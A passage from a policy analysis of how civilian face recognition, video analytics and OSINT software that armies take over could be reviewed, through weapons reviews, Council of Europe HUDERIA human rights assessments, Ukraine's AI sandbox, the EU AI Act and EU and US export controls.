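| Checking faces at a checkpoint, with detention possible | No review, unless matches also feed targeting | Review as good practice | No review |
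| Locating a unit from posts or camera feeds so that artillery can hit it | Review | Review required | Probably no review |
| Recognising targets on board an attack drone | Review | Review required | Review |

The broad reading seems more convincing, since a list of targets can affect an attack more than the choice of shell does. But it still leaves checkpoints largely uncovered, where civilians are most likely to encounter civilian software.

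### The defence ministries' own rules

Armies also have internal policies on AI, which fill some of this gap.

The best-known US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive requires all weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", which American diplomats have described as deliberately flexible wording.

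The directive applies to purchased civilian software that becomes part of such a weapon. It is much less clear that the directive applies to software that only proposes targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, finds no obvious place in the directive's definitions for AI agents that plan operations and offer commanders courses of action. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the Pentagon treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring a good deal of commercial software under the directive.

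The Pentagon has had an opportunity to make that change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave it 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The memorandum also encourages faster adoption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an instruction to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology for mission use, while keeping fielded systems robust and controllable and lines of accountability clear.

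NSPM-11 may matter more for purchased tools because of what it revoked. It rescinds President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 and orders new policy on AI in national security systems, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The Biden memorandum had directed agencies to set minimum risk-management practices for high-impact uses of AI, whether or not a weapon was involved, so it could cover an OSINT platform that 3000.09 would not. How much protection remains depends on the replacement policy. The privacy group EPIC is pessimistic, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the new text's references to civil liberties "lip service".

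Britain's equivalent is broader. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, including systems the ministry buys and systems unrelated to weapons. Teams must assess ethical risks over a system's life, and named senior officers are responsible for making sure they do. As written, the directive would cover a face search service for checkpoints. But the ministry checks its own compliance, and a person whom the software misidentified could not use the directive to demand an explanation.

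NATO adopted six principles for responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to purchased systems as well as those developed in-house, and NATO itself bought a version of Maven in 2025. Cheverton reports that the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard to turn the principles into checks, but NATO had not made it public by mid-2025. NATO cannot enforce the principles. Members may comply because allied systems need to work together, but that need seems more likely to lead to common data formats than to careful treatment of detainees.

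### Who checks the reviewers?

Critics object that outsiders have to take nearly all of this on trust. Fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct weapons reviews, a figure that Buchan takes from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019). The figure is old and some states may conduct reviews without saying so, but it is far below the more than 170 that have accepted the duty. States that do conduct reviews usually keep them secret, which Buchan acknowledges leads to uneven rigour and to doubts about whether some reviews happen at all. A state can most easily leave out the software that is hardest to classify as a weapon, and outsiders would not know.

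Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision, wants states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm those functions cause. It also wants people to have a right to refuse the use of their personal data in such systems. Disclosing harm after the event seems achievable. It is hard to see how an army could honour the right of refusal in a war, because enemy soldiers would exercise it.

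Defenders of the state's role reply that a review was never the main safeguard, because commanders remain legally responsible for each attack. The ICRC agrees that, under the law, humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that the people who use a system must comply with the law whatever the system recommends. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that American policy similarly requires those who authorise or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. A commander cannot escape this duty by blaming a supplier, and it applies to the use of an OSINT platform as fully as to the use of a missile, however lawyers classify the platform.

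This answer deals with part of the objection, since an attack is still subject to the law even if the tool used in it escaped review. But a commander who is responsible for an attack still lacks the information that a review would have provided. An officer with minutes to decide cannot find out, for example, that the software confuses ambulances with army vans in snow. The ICRC warns that people under stress tend to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, and that they may become a "human rubber stamp".

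Responsibility after the event also has gaps. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so an officer who honestly and reasonably relied on a wrong output may have committed no crime, although the state may still owe reparation. Someone also has to establish what the officer saw on the screen. In the Minab case, the Pentagon has the best access to that evidence, and it has not released its findings.

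States can be more open without exposing their operations. Australia has published its guide to conducting reviews, and France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures and agree on best practice. But outsiders would not learn from either measure whether a particular army had reviewed a given face recognition service, or what conditions it had set.

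## The case for a human rights assessment that follows the tool into war

Supporters of a human rights assessment start with the people a piece of equipment affects, so they do not need to decide whether it counts as a means of warfare, the question that begins a weapons review. If soldiers may detain a man because software matched his face, that is reason enough to examine the software, even if government lawyers would not classify it as a weapon.

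Advocates of reassessment argue that the harm an AI system does depends on whom people use it on, what data they give it and what they do with the output. An assessment for the intended purpose takes all three as given. Moving the tool into war nearly always changes what people do with the output, and often changes the people and the data as well. The original assessment then no longer describes how the tool is used, and somebody needs to write a new one.

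This argument is hard to dispute after the cases in Ukraine. Clearview searched the same kind of scraped photographs for a Ukrainian checkpoint as for an American police station, and the car park camera in Kyiv was useful to Russian intelligence without any change to its software. The argument shows that an old assessment is out of date, but not, as some supporters would like, that a civilian should write the new one or that an army must wait for it. A defence ministry could accept the whole argument and promise to do the new assessment itself.

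The case depends largely on whether a human rights method would find things that a weapons review misses. The most developed candidate is HUDERIA. Ministers of the Council of Europe approved the methodology in February 2025 and a long set of supporting risk lists in February 2026. Both companies and public bodies can use them. The method has four elements: a context-based risk analysis, stakeholder engagement, a risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. Users keep reviewing the results for as long as the system is in use. They may change the order of the elements or leave parts out.

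### Context-based risk analysis

Suppose the supermarket chain uses its video analytics platform to recognise vehicles in its car parks, so that staff can fine drivers who overstay. An army then buys the platform to follow vehicles near the front.

The assessors start by recording the system's purpose, its main components, where people will use it, how far a human intervenes and what data it processes. They also list the groups it may affect and who is responsible for what. Nearly every entry would differ between the army's assessment and the supermarket's, though the code is the same.

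They then work through the risk lists, which cover the system's application, design and deployment. Several entries fit the cases in Ukraine and Iran quite well. One concerns the motives and opportunities a system gives people to break into it, which was the weakness in the Kyiv cameras. Another concerns outdated data, which the leaks describe at Minab. A third concerns "illusory" human oversight, where a person nominally supervises a task that the software largely carries out.

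Risk factor B.6.7, the source of the advice to update or repeat an assessment after repurposing, lists dual use alongside "scope creep" and "capability escalation". The Council of Europe adds that the potential for repurposing often comes from design decisions, such as modular architectures, transferable models and open interfaces. A developer can therefore foresee some of it. For example, if any other program can read the platform's vehicle tracks, an army can quickly connect them to its targeting software, and the developer knows this when the product goes on sale.

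Next, the assessors map the possible effects on rights, using a list of 17 areas of concern. The entry on physical liberty covers two risks that could also arise at a checkpoint. Officials may use an AI tool's inferences to justify detention even when the inferences are wrong, and acting on them without further checks can make it harder for the detained person to challenge the decision.

The lists still fit war poorly in some respects. The list of sectors includes policing, border control, prisons and private security, but not defence. Assessors can still assess a military use, because the list is only illustrative and a separate risk factor covers high-impact functions in any sector. A bigger problem is that the legal references cite human rights treaties but not the Geneva Conventions. An assessor who followed these references would not be reminded that an enemy soldier may be a lawful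 target, or that an attacker must weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The assessment team for the army's platform would need a military lawyer, which the method at least allows for by recommending a team with a range of expertise.

The analysis ends with triage. If serious effects are unlikely, the assessors can stop there. They can also stop if they conclude that nobody should build or use the system at all. To help with that decision, HUDERIA provides six "zero questions", which for the army's platform might run as follows:

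- Is AI appropriate for the problem, or would existing methods do better? A drone crew may already be following the lorries.
- Will the system meet the user's needs? The army may need to tell types of lorry apart, which no supermarket does.
- Will its effects be fair to different groups? Farmers who drive old army lorries would be at more risk than people who drive hatchbacks.
- Are the data good enough? Footage of a well-lit car park says little about a muddy track at dusk.
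- Are there enough people and money to manage the risks?
- How might somebody misuse the system, or use it beyond its intended purpose?

Because HUDERIA includes a question about misuse, it covers more than a weapons review, which according to Buchan covers only normal or expected use. The supermarket's own assessor could therefore raise possible military use years before any army showed an interest.

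### Stakeholder engagement

The assessors then decide whether to consult the people affected, and how. HUDERIA gives priority to people who are disproportionately at risk, are especially vulnerable to the harm, or have little influence over how others design and use the system. A displaced woman without papers at a checkpoint meets all three descriptions.

Before they talk to anyone, the assessors should consider how their own backgrounds limit what they can see, which is called "positionality reflection". A team of young engineers in Kyiv, for example, may not know that people from a front-line village cross the same checkpoint every week to collect a pension, or that half of them share a surname. The assessors then set the aims of the consultation, choose a method, carry it out and, where appropriate, publish their findings.

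All of this is optional, and the Council of Europe accepts that time, resources and the difficulty of reaching isolated groups will affect the choice of method. Its detailed guidance on engagement was still a draft in April 2026. According to the Council's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), members of the responsible committee wanted more attention paid to people a system affects only indirectly. In a war, these would include the families of detainees and the neighbours of anyone an army wrongly decides to attack.

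### Scoring one wrong match

In the risk and impact assessment, the assessors examine each possible harm in more detail, judging its severity and then its probability. Severity combines scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects, and for how long) and reversibility (how far anyone could undo it). HUDERIA lets users decide how to combine scale, scope, reversibility and probability, using numbers, a matrix, a set of rules or plain judgement. The scores below and the formula are therefore invented.

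Suppose the platform wrongly matches a baker's van to a vehicle on a list. An assessor scores the harm from 1 to 4 on scale, scope, reversibility and probability, with 4 for the most serious, most widespread, least reversible or most likely harm. The total is the sum of the first three scores, multiplied by the probability score.

| Variable | Supermarket car park | Near the front |
|---|---|---|
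| Scale | 2: a fine and an unpleasant argument | 4: the driver may die in an attack |
| Scope | 2: the driver and a few others like him | 2: the driver and anyone close to the van |
| Reversibility | 1: the shop cancels the fine and apologises | 4: nobody can undo a death |
| Probability | 2: good light and fixed cameras | 3: dusk, smoke and mud on the number plates |
| Total | (2 + 2 + 1) × 2 = 10 | (4 + 2 + 4) × 3 = 30 |

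The total triples, although the software and the mistake are the same. Most of the increase comes from scale and reversibility, which depend on what people do after the match. Even if the platform were as accurate at the front as in the car park, and probability stayed at 2, the wartime total would be 20. A supplier therefore cannot rebut the case for a new assessment just by showing that the platform is as accurate in wartime.

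A total like this can also mislead. Suppose the army adds a second check, so that a wrongful attack becomes very unlikely and would kill only the driver. The low scope and low probability bring the score down to (4 + 1 + 4) × 1 = 9, which is lower than the score for a wrong parking fine. Anyone who ranked the two harms by their totals would deal with the fine before a potentially fatal attack.

If the assessors multiply all four variables instead, the order changes, with the unlikely death scoring 4 × 1 × 4 × 1 = 16 and the parking fine 2 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 8. Neither formula is inherently correct, because the scores only rank harms. Scoring 4 for scale does not make death twice as bad as a parking fine that scores 2. The Council of Europe suggests that any method of combining the variables should account for grave harms to few people as well as mild harms to many. A simple way to do that is to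 put any harm that scores 4 for both scale and reversibility at the top of the list, whatever its total.

Probability is also hard to score because it depends on whether the assessor considers one traveller or the whole checkpoint. At the checkpoint described earlier, any one traveller has a small chance of a wrong match, but the software is almost certain to flag somebody wrongly over a day. An assessor could reasonably score the probability as 1 for the traveller or 4 for the checkpoint, so any published score should state which it refers to.

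### Mitigation and later review

The assessors then decide how to address each harm, following HUDERIA's mitigation hierarchy, in order of preference: avoid, mitigate, restore, compensate. The army could avoid the harm by keeping its platform's vehicle matches out of targeting, or mitigate it by requiring a recent drone image before anyone acts on a match. If soldiers have wrongly detained the baker, they can restore his position by releasing him and taking his van off the list, and the state can compensate him for the days he lost.

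If an army using the tool kills someone by mistake, it can only compensate the family. This is a good reason to do the human rights assessment before the tool reaches the front, even though a supermarket manager using it can learn from complaints and correct most mistakes afterwards.

The plan should also name the people responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, explain how those affected can seek a remedy. Seeking a remedy is difficult for someone detained at a checkpoint if nobody tells them about the face search. The Council of Europe recommends giving people information they can use in proceedings about decisions that affect them. Even a slip of paper recording that soldiers ran a face search would help, and it would reveal little to an infiltrator who had just watched them do it.

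The assessors then carry out the iterative review, revisiting their conclusions as the system or the world changes. The Council of Europe's reasons for another look include changes in the legal and social environment and shifts in behaviour that make the training data less reliable. War brings all of these at once. A curfew makes any van on the road at night look suspicious, and volunteers start to carry army supplies in their own cars. Software trained on traffic from before the invasion would misjudge what is normal. The council recommends more frequent reviews when conditions change quickly, but users set their own timetable.

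### Ukraine's pilot

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation piloted the method on real products in 2024 and 2025, during the war. The pilot began with a webinar on 11 September 2024. The announcement in the IT Ukraine Association's *Responsible AI* (2024) lists the law firm Juscutum as co-organiser and the American and British aid programmes as funders. It invited companies to test their own AI systems in later workshops, so the participants were volunteers.

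The fullest account of the pilot is *From Treaty to Practice*, by David Leslie and Sofia Klymchuk. Each company had a mentor with a legal focus, who helped it complete the steps and turn abstract criteria into documents and design decisions. The account is enthusiastic, as one would expect from two people close to the project. Leslie is a professor at Queen Mary University of London, which helped to develop HUDERIA, and Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister.

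The products included an AI video analytics platform and an OSINT analytics platform, both of a kind that armies use in war. The others were assistive technology for autism and trauma recovery, a career planning tool, a fitness app that uses computer vision, and software that fills in doctors' reports. HUDERIA is meant to be a single method that works for all of these, and the range of products was a reasonable test of that.

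Participants mainly asked for a tool to check compliance with the EU's AI Act alongside HUDERIA, basic training in human rights, and more concrete examples of how severe a risk would be for different groups of people. The organisers gave them an introductory presentation on rights during the pilot. The request for examples matters most for wartime use. In the scored example, the car park and the front differ mostly in severity, which these companies found hard to judge even with a mentor. A developer who has never seen a military checkpoint would probably find it even harder.

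Neither the ministry nor the Council of Europe appears to have published an assessment of the video analytics or OSINT platform, and Leslie and Klymchuk do not name the companies. It is therefore unclear how the pilot teams treated wartime use. They may have examined it closely, since the country was at war, or they may equally have assessed only the civilian product described in each company's brochure.

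In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the services of its AI sandbox, where start-ups get free expert advice and can test products with access to regulators. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *One year after the adoption of the Sandbox resolution* (2025) reports that the team has 25 specialists, 11 of them lawyers. HUDERIA is one of several legal checks, alongside audits of personal data, intellectual property and compliance with the AI Act.

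Artellence, which makes OSINT software and has developed its own face recognition system, was the first company to complete sandbox testing, according to *The first company successfully completed testing within the Sandbox* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2025). It is unclear whether Artellence supplied the OSINT platform in the earlier pilot. The announcement includes praise for the support the company received but no findings about its product.

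By June 2026 the sandbox had received more than 80 applications and 15 companies had completed testing, in sectors that included defence, according to *One year of the AI and blockchain Sandbox* (2026) by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. The report does not include the number of companies that had a HUDERIA assessment. The presence of defence companies is encouraging for anyone who thinks human rights assessors and armies can work together.

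However, outsiders can learn very little from the sandbox. The experts sign non-disclosure agreements, and the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine promised in *Free audit and consultations for innovative startups* that test data and identified risks would be available only to the participating company. This is a sensible way to get start-ups to admit their problems, but it also means that an army that later buys the product may never see the list of risks unless the seller hands it over. The seller has some reason not to, because the ministry presents a positive assessment as a "green light" for investors, and a list of ways the product could get people killed would make it less attractive to them.

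More may become public, because the sandbox team is due to give the government a full report, with proposals for new legislation, by the end of 2026. Olha Osinska, who heads the sandbox, also presented the work to the Council of Europe's AI committee in November 2025. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) records that Italy's delegation asked what public authorities gain from the sandbox. The Ukrainian delegation replied that regulators learn which problems companies run into and can use this when they make policy.

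A follow-on project covers Ukraine and Moldova. The Council of Europe's *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups* calls it the first large-scale national application of HUDERIA and says its products include simplified assessment tools, document templates and a prototype for AI-assisted evaluation. Simpler tools should help small companies, which cannot spare a lawyer for weeks. But simple forms tend to cover the product as its maker describes it, which is where an assessor is most likely to miss a military use.

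Ukraine's general guidance has the same civilian slant. UkrINTEI's *Створення безпечних ШІ-продуктів* summarises five recommendations, based on HUDERIA, from the Ministry of Digital Transformation, its AI advisory committee and Juscutum. One is to choose open data sets that meet ethical standards. The ministry followed with a longer guide in June 2025, *Рекомендації з відповідальної розробки систем із використанням технологій штучного інтелекту*. Its human rights chapter has separate parts on impact assessment, discrimination, human oversight, consumer protection and product liability, but none on military use.

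### Who has to do it, and when

HUDERIA is voluntary, so a company that expects an unwelcome result can skip the assessment. The Council of Europe also stresses that HUDERIA's risk lists are neither minimum standards nor examples of best practice. The related treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, contains binding duties on risk management, but its exemptions limit how far these duties apply to defence.

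The EU has a binding counterpart in Article 27 of the AI Act, which requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of certain high-risk systems. The duty falls on deployers, the organisations that use a system, and not on its developer. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A police force that adopts face recognition to identify people at a distance would normally have to do the assessment, but a shop that uses the same software against thieves would not, because it is neither a public body nor a provider of public services.

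Article 27 requires the deployer to describe how and for how long it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific risks they face, how humans will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. In most cases the deployer must also notify a regulator of the results. The required content is similar to HUDERIA's, but Article 27 does not require the deployer to consult anyone.

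Article 27 has a clearer rule on updates. If the deployer considers that any of the required information has changed or gone out of date, it must update that information. A police force that started to use its shoplifting gallery at a checkpoint would have new people, risks and consequences to describe. But the deployer decides whether anything has changed. The description also has to follow the system's intended purpose, so it is poorly suited to recording a use that the provider never intended. And the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so an army would not have to assess them, even though this is the use for which supporters of reassessment most want a binding duty.

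The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the general duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. For the group of uses to which Article 27 applies, the rules would take effect by 2 December 2027 at the latest, up to 16 months later than planned.

Buyers can make HUDERIA compulsory, which gives its supporters a decent answer to the complaint that it is voluntary. A defence ministry could refuse to buy any face recognition or OSINT product without a current assessment that covers the planned military use. Leslie and Klymchuk mention public procurement as one way forward for Ukraine, and in April 2026 the Council of Europe committee set up a working group on procurement guidelines. Such a condition would not cover donated software, as Clearview's was, unless the ministry extended it to donations. A ministry that preferred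 not to know the risks could also leave the condition out. Binding law has not solved that problem either, since few of the states legally required to review weapons are known to do so.

The lack of a fixed trigger is more serious. People rarely notice when a tool's purpose changes. The uses of face recognition in Ukraine multiplied over many months, and each step probably looked small to the officials who took it. A rule that requires a review when the context changes depends on somebody deciding that it has changed.

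A more definite trigger would not be hard to write. The assessment could lapse when a new kind of user gets access, the operator adds a new list of people to search for, or an output can lead to detention or an attack for the first time. A clerk could check each of these without having to define "context". The main danger is that every assessment in the country would lapse on the day of an invasion, when nobody has time to replace them.

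The best way round this is to write the wartime assessment in peacetime. HUDERIA already directs assessors to consider use beyond the intended purpose, and they could add a section on who would see the output if the army took over the system, what they might do to people because of it, and which uses should still be ruled out. On the first day of a war, an officer would then have a few pages to check against the facts instead of a blank form. This would add a small expense for many products that are never used in war, but the expense seems worthwhile for a face recognition service sold in a country with a hostile neighbour.

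### Consulting people under martial law

Consultation is the part of HUDERIA that fits war least well. Many of the people most at risk have fled, live under occupation or are afraid to speak to officials. A public meeting on how the face search works would also help infiltrators, and martial law may restrict meetings. An army could reasonably say that the engagement element is impossible to carry out.

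In *Safeguarding human rights in the sphere of AI in Ukraine*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which supports civil society groups, reports that it helped two Ukrainian organisations after the full-scale invasion. CEDEM and Digital Security Lab Ukraine worked with ECNL to examine how AI could affect civilians in the conflict, paying particular attention to face recognition under martial law. After ECNL, civil society groups and Ukrainian officials discussed the matter online, government representatives asked the Ukrainian groups to draft recommendations and carry out human rights impact assessments of some AI applications that the public sector was developing.

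So officials asked for such assessments even while their country was under attack. ECNL's short account records the request but no finished assessment and no change in how anyone used face recognition, so it is evidence that consultation can begin in wartime, but not yet that it improves anything. The applications came from the public sector in general, and nothing indicates that they included the army's most sensitive systems.

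Work done before the full-scale invasion explains much of this. In 2021, ECNL and CEDEM brought together a core group of civil society organisations and AI experts, which worked on common positions on issues such as biometric surveillance. CEDEM also produced a study of face recognition, and the Ministry of Digital Transformation took part in its events, so officials already knew whom to consult when the invasion began. A government that waits until martial law to look for independent experts on face recognition will probably not find them in time.

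Other Ukrainian groups have kept working on the subject. In *Штучний інтелект та права людини*, Коваленко and Войнов (2024) examined AI and human rights in national security and defence for the Ukrainian Helsinki Human Rights Union, an association of 26 organisations. Digital Security Lab Ukraine is now an observer on the Council of Europe committee writing the engagement guidance, so it can argue for advice that suits a country at war.

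Organisations like these can partly stand in for people an assessor cannot reach. A lawyer who represents detainees will know how soldiers explain a detention, and whether they ever mention a face search. A charity that helps displaced families will know how many of them have lost their papers. Both can talk to a defence ministry in confidence, which removes most of the worry about infiltrators. It is much harder to find someone who can speak for a villager on the other side of the front, whose photograph may already be in the gallery and who will first encounter the software when the army arrives.

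## The case for controlling who may buy the tool and for what use

An export authority has more power than a human rights assessor, who can seldom stop a sale, or military lawyers, who review software only once their own army wants it. Where a company needs a licence to sell a product abroad, an official can ask before the sale who will use it and for what, and can refuse the licence.

Supporters of export control think it matters a great deal that the check comes before delivery, when the buyer still wants something and has a reason to answer questions. Once the software is on the buyer's own machines, a foreign licensing official has little influence over how it is used. The official also doesn't depend on the tool, unlike an army that reviews its own purchases or a company that assesses its own product, and may have learned things about the buyer from an embassy or an allied government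 that the seller would never hear.

Companies have to take export law seriously because breaking it is expensive, whereas there is no fine for skipping a HUDERIA assessment. Cadence Design, an American maker of chip design software, faced $140 million in penalties and forfeitures in 2025 over unlicensed exports. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the authorities said one of Cadence's customers was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology.

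### Control lists and catch-all controls

A control list describes items by their technical features, and a company normally needs a licence to export anything on it, whoever the buyer is. A catch-all control requires a licence for unlisted items, depending on their expected end use or end user. Lists are easier to apply because an engineer can compare the product with the description. A catch-all can cover products that nobody thought to list, but somebody has to find out how the buyer plans to use the product.

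The surveillance entries on today's lists originated in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees common lists of arms and dual-use goods. The Libyan government's use of interception tools led to controls on telecoms interception systems in 2012, according to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024). (This council represents EU member governments and is separate from the Council of Europe, which produced HUDERIA.) In 2013 the Wassenaar states added systems that create and control "intrusion software", which secretly gains access to phones and computers, and systems that analyse traffic across a national internet network. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts five categories of cyber-surveillance tools that the EU has added to its list since 2013.

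None of these entries covers face recognition, video analytics or an ordinary OSINT platform. The internet surveillance entry comes closest to OSINT because it covers systems that map who is in contact with whom. But it applies to systems that take data from an internet provider's core network, not to software that reads what people post. Only suppliers of the first kind would need a licence, even if both kinds produced almost identical charts of the same family.

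This is partly deliberate. SIPRI describes the listed tools as "single-use" technologies, designed for police and intelligence agencies, and says governments have avoided listing truly dual-use tools for fear of disrupting trade in legitimate cybersecurity products. New entries have also become hard to agree on, because Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member.

### What the EU's catch-alls cover

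The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 requires a licence for everything on its control list, Annex I. Whether other products need one depends largely on Articles 4, 5 and 9.

Article 4 deals with military end-use, but it mostly does not cover tools that move into wartime use. It applies only if the buyer's country or the destination is under an arms embargo, and it defines military end-use as building the product into an item on a national military list, or using it to make, test or maintain such items. A soldier who runs video analytics on a laptop to follow lorries is doing none of these things, so Article 4 would probably not stop even an embargoed army from buying the software for that purpose. Sanctions fill some of this gap, and by 2024 the EU had used them to restrict surveillance equipment for Belarus, Iran, Syria, Myanmar and Venezuela.

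Article 5, introduced in 2021, covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law, whether or not there is an embargo. An ordinary military use does not trigger the article, so an army that meant to follow the law of war could buy such an item freely.

The authority can require a licence by telling the exporter that the items "are or may be" intended for a prohibited use. The exporter must notify the authority only once it is aware that the items are intended for such a use, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may pass stricter laws that apply as soon as an exporter has grounds for suspicion.

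Under Article 9, a member state can control any unlisted dual-use item for reasons of public security or human rights, whether or not the item works covertly. Germany and Spain, for example, have national entries for systems that store surveillance data for later use by the authorities. Under Article 10, another member state can then require a licence for an item on that national list, if it informs the exporter that the item may be intended for a use of concern. A government worried about face recognition could therefore list it without waiting for the EU or the Wassenaar group.

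#### "Specially designed" for "covert surveillance"

Article 5 applies only to cyber-surveillance items. Under the regulation's definition, a dual-use product belongs in this group if its maker "specially designed" it for the "covert surveillance of natural persons", and if it does this by taking or examining data from computer or telecoms systems.

The member governments' guidelines, which the European Commission issued as Recommendation 2024/2659, explain these words. "Specially designed" means that the product was developed mainly for covert surveillance, though it may have other uses. Surveillance is covert if the person cannot objectively expect it. It can be covert even in a public place, if somebody diverts the data to a purpose that the people being filmed were not told about. "Natural persons" excludes objects, sites and machines, so a tool that only follows vehicles would appear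 to fall outside the definition, even though following a vehicle also means following its driver.

The guidelines discuss three technologies that are close to the line:

- **Face recognition** does not automatically qualify. It could if it can monitor or analyse stored video, but the exporter must still examine whether covert surveillance was its main purpose.
- **Location tracking** may deserve particular vigilance, because its potential for mass surveillance has grown. The guidelines mention both police and commercial uses, such as following staff who work off-site, but do not say where the line falls between them.
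- **Video surveillance** cameras that film public spaces are not covered, because they do not collect data from information or telecommunication systems. However, a whole system that combines cameras with AI could be.

The definition excludes cameras but may cover complete video systems. This is awkward for analytics companies, which often sell only the software part of such a system. OSINT platforms have no separate entry.

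### What an exporter has to check

An exporter is "aware" only if it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse, and a theoretical risk is not enough. However, the exporter cannot simply avoid finding out, because the guidelines also expect it to take steps to learn about the risks.

The company first works out whether its product might be a cyber-surveillance item. It then considers how someone could misuse the product, on its own or as part of a larger system. Warning signs include advertising that mentions covert surveillance, or reports that a government has used a similar product for repression.

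Next, the company looks at the buyer and any resellers. It reads the buyer's statement of end use, learns about human rights in the destination, and considers whether the product could reach someone else. One warning sign is a buyer that belongs to an army or other armed group with a record of repression or serious violations in a past conflict. The company should make these checks "before and during any transaction", so they could continue for years if the product is a software subscription.

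Finally, it should act on what it finds by stopping activities that contribute to abuses, drawing up a plan to correct them, and telling the authorities what it has learned.

This is a fair amount of investigation for a small software company, and it resembles the early stages of a human rights assessment. But the guidelines are not binding. Article 5 legally requires exporters only to notify the authority, and only once they are aware. SIPRI reported in October 2024 that governments had made limited use of the catch-all, probably in part because exporters were unsure how to apply it. Businesses had asked for worked case studies, but the final guidelines did not include any.

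### One sale, before and after the fighting starts

Suppose a company in Brno sells a video analytics platform to the police of a port city in a non-EU country that is at peace and under no arms embargo. The platform follows people and vehicles across 400 street cameras, all in plain view, and the police want it for traffic and street crime. They also buy an add-on that searches recorded footage for faces on a wanted list.

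Eighteen months later, a neighbouring country invades. The army moves into the police control room and loads its own list of suspected collaborators. Soldiers begin to detain people whose faces match someone on it. The table shows how EU law would probably apply at each stage.

| Event | Is an EU licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the basic platform | Probably not | It is not on Annex I, and covert surveillance is not its main purpose |
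| Sale of the face search add-on | Only if the Czech authorities require one | It might be a cyber-surveillance item, but the company knows of no planned misuse |
| The army takes over the control room | No | The company exports nothing |
| An update to the add-on, after credible reports of arbitrary detention | Possibly | The company may have to notify the authorities, who then decide |
| An update for an army that is building the platform into a military drone | Possibly, if the country is now under an embargo | This counts as military end-use under Article 4 |
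| Continued access to a cloud version | Unclear | The customer may never receive a copy of the software |
| Training soldiers by telephone | Usually not | The rule on technical assistance covers only items on Annex I, unless national law extends it |

The danger to civilians rises most at the takeover of the control room, which EU export law does not cover. If the company had needed a licence for the original sale, the Czech authorities could now suspend or revoke it. That would stop further deliveries but would not remove the copy in the control room.

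The update gives them a second chance, because each new version sent abroad is a new export and the company has to consider it in light of what it knows by then. After a UN body has described the detentions, the company could hardly deny knowing about them. But that knowledge matters only if the add-on is a cyber-surveillance item. If it is not, the company may know exactly what the soldiers are doing and still have no duty under Article 5 to tell anyone.

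Refusing an update can also do harm. If the new version works better in smoke and poor light, withholding it leaves soldiers with software that makes more mistakes. The authorities would have to judge whether the improvement would spare more people from wrongful detention than it would expose to persecution. The answer probably depends on whether the army is mostly detaining people the software has misidentified or persecuting people it has identified correctly.

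Suppose instead that the platform runs on servers in Brno and the police log in through a browser. The regulation's definition of an export includes making software available in electronic form to people abroad, which might cover this. But a lawyer could argue that a customer who uploads footage and receives alerts has never been given the software. The regulation mentions the cloud only in its preamble, where it suggests using general licences or an agreed interpretation to reduce paperwork. Even if the cloud version counts as an export, it is unclear whether the export happens once, when the police get their passwords, or every time they log in.

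### How the American rules differ

An American company would have to consider who was buying the product more than what it was designed for. The main rule on armies is *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports. For Russia and Belarus, an exporter that knows the buyer is a military end user needs a licence for anything subject to US export rules. For China, Venezuela, Nicaragua, Burma and Cambodia, it needs one only for items on a supplementary list. Almost all applications face refusal or a presumption of refusal.

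The American definitions are much broader than the EU's. Under them, military end-use includes anything that supports the operation or maintenance of military equipment, and a military end user can be a national police force as well as an army.

A stricter rule covers military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* requires a licence to supply anything subject to US export rules to bodies such as Russia's GRU or the intelligence arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. An exporter would therefore need a licence to supply an American OSINT platform to the GRU, even though the platform is not on any list. Both rules were still in force in February 2026, when the Bureau confirmed that they would continue to apply to Cambodia.

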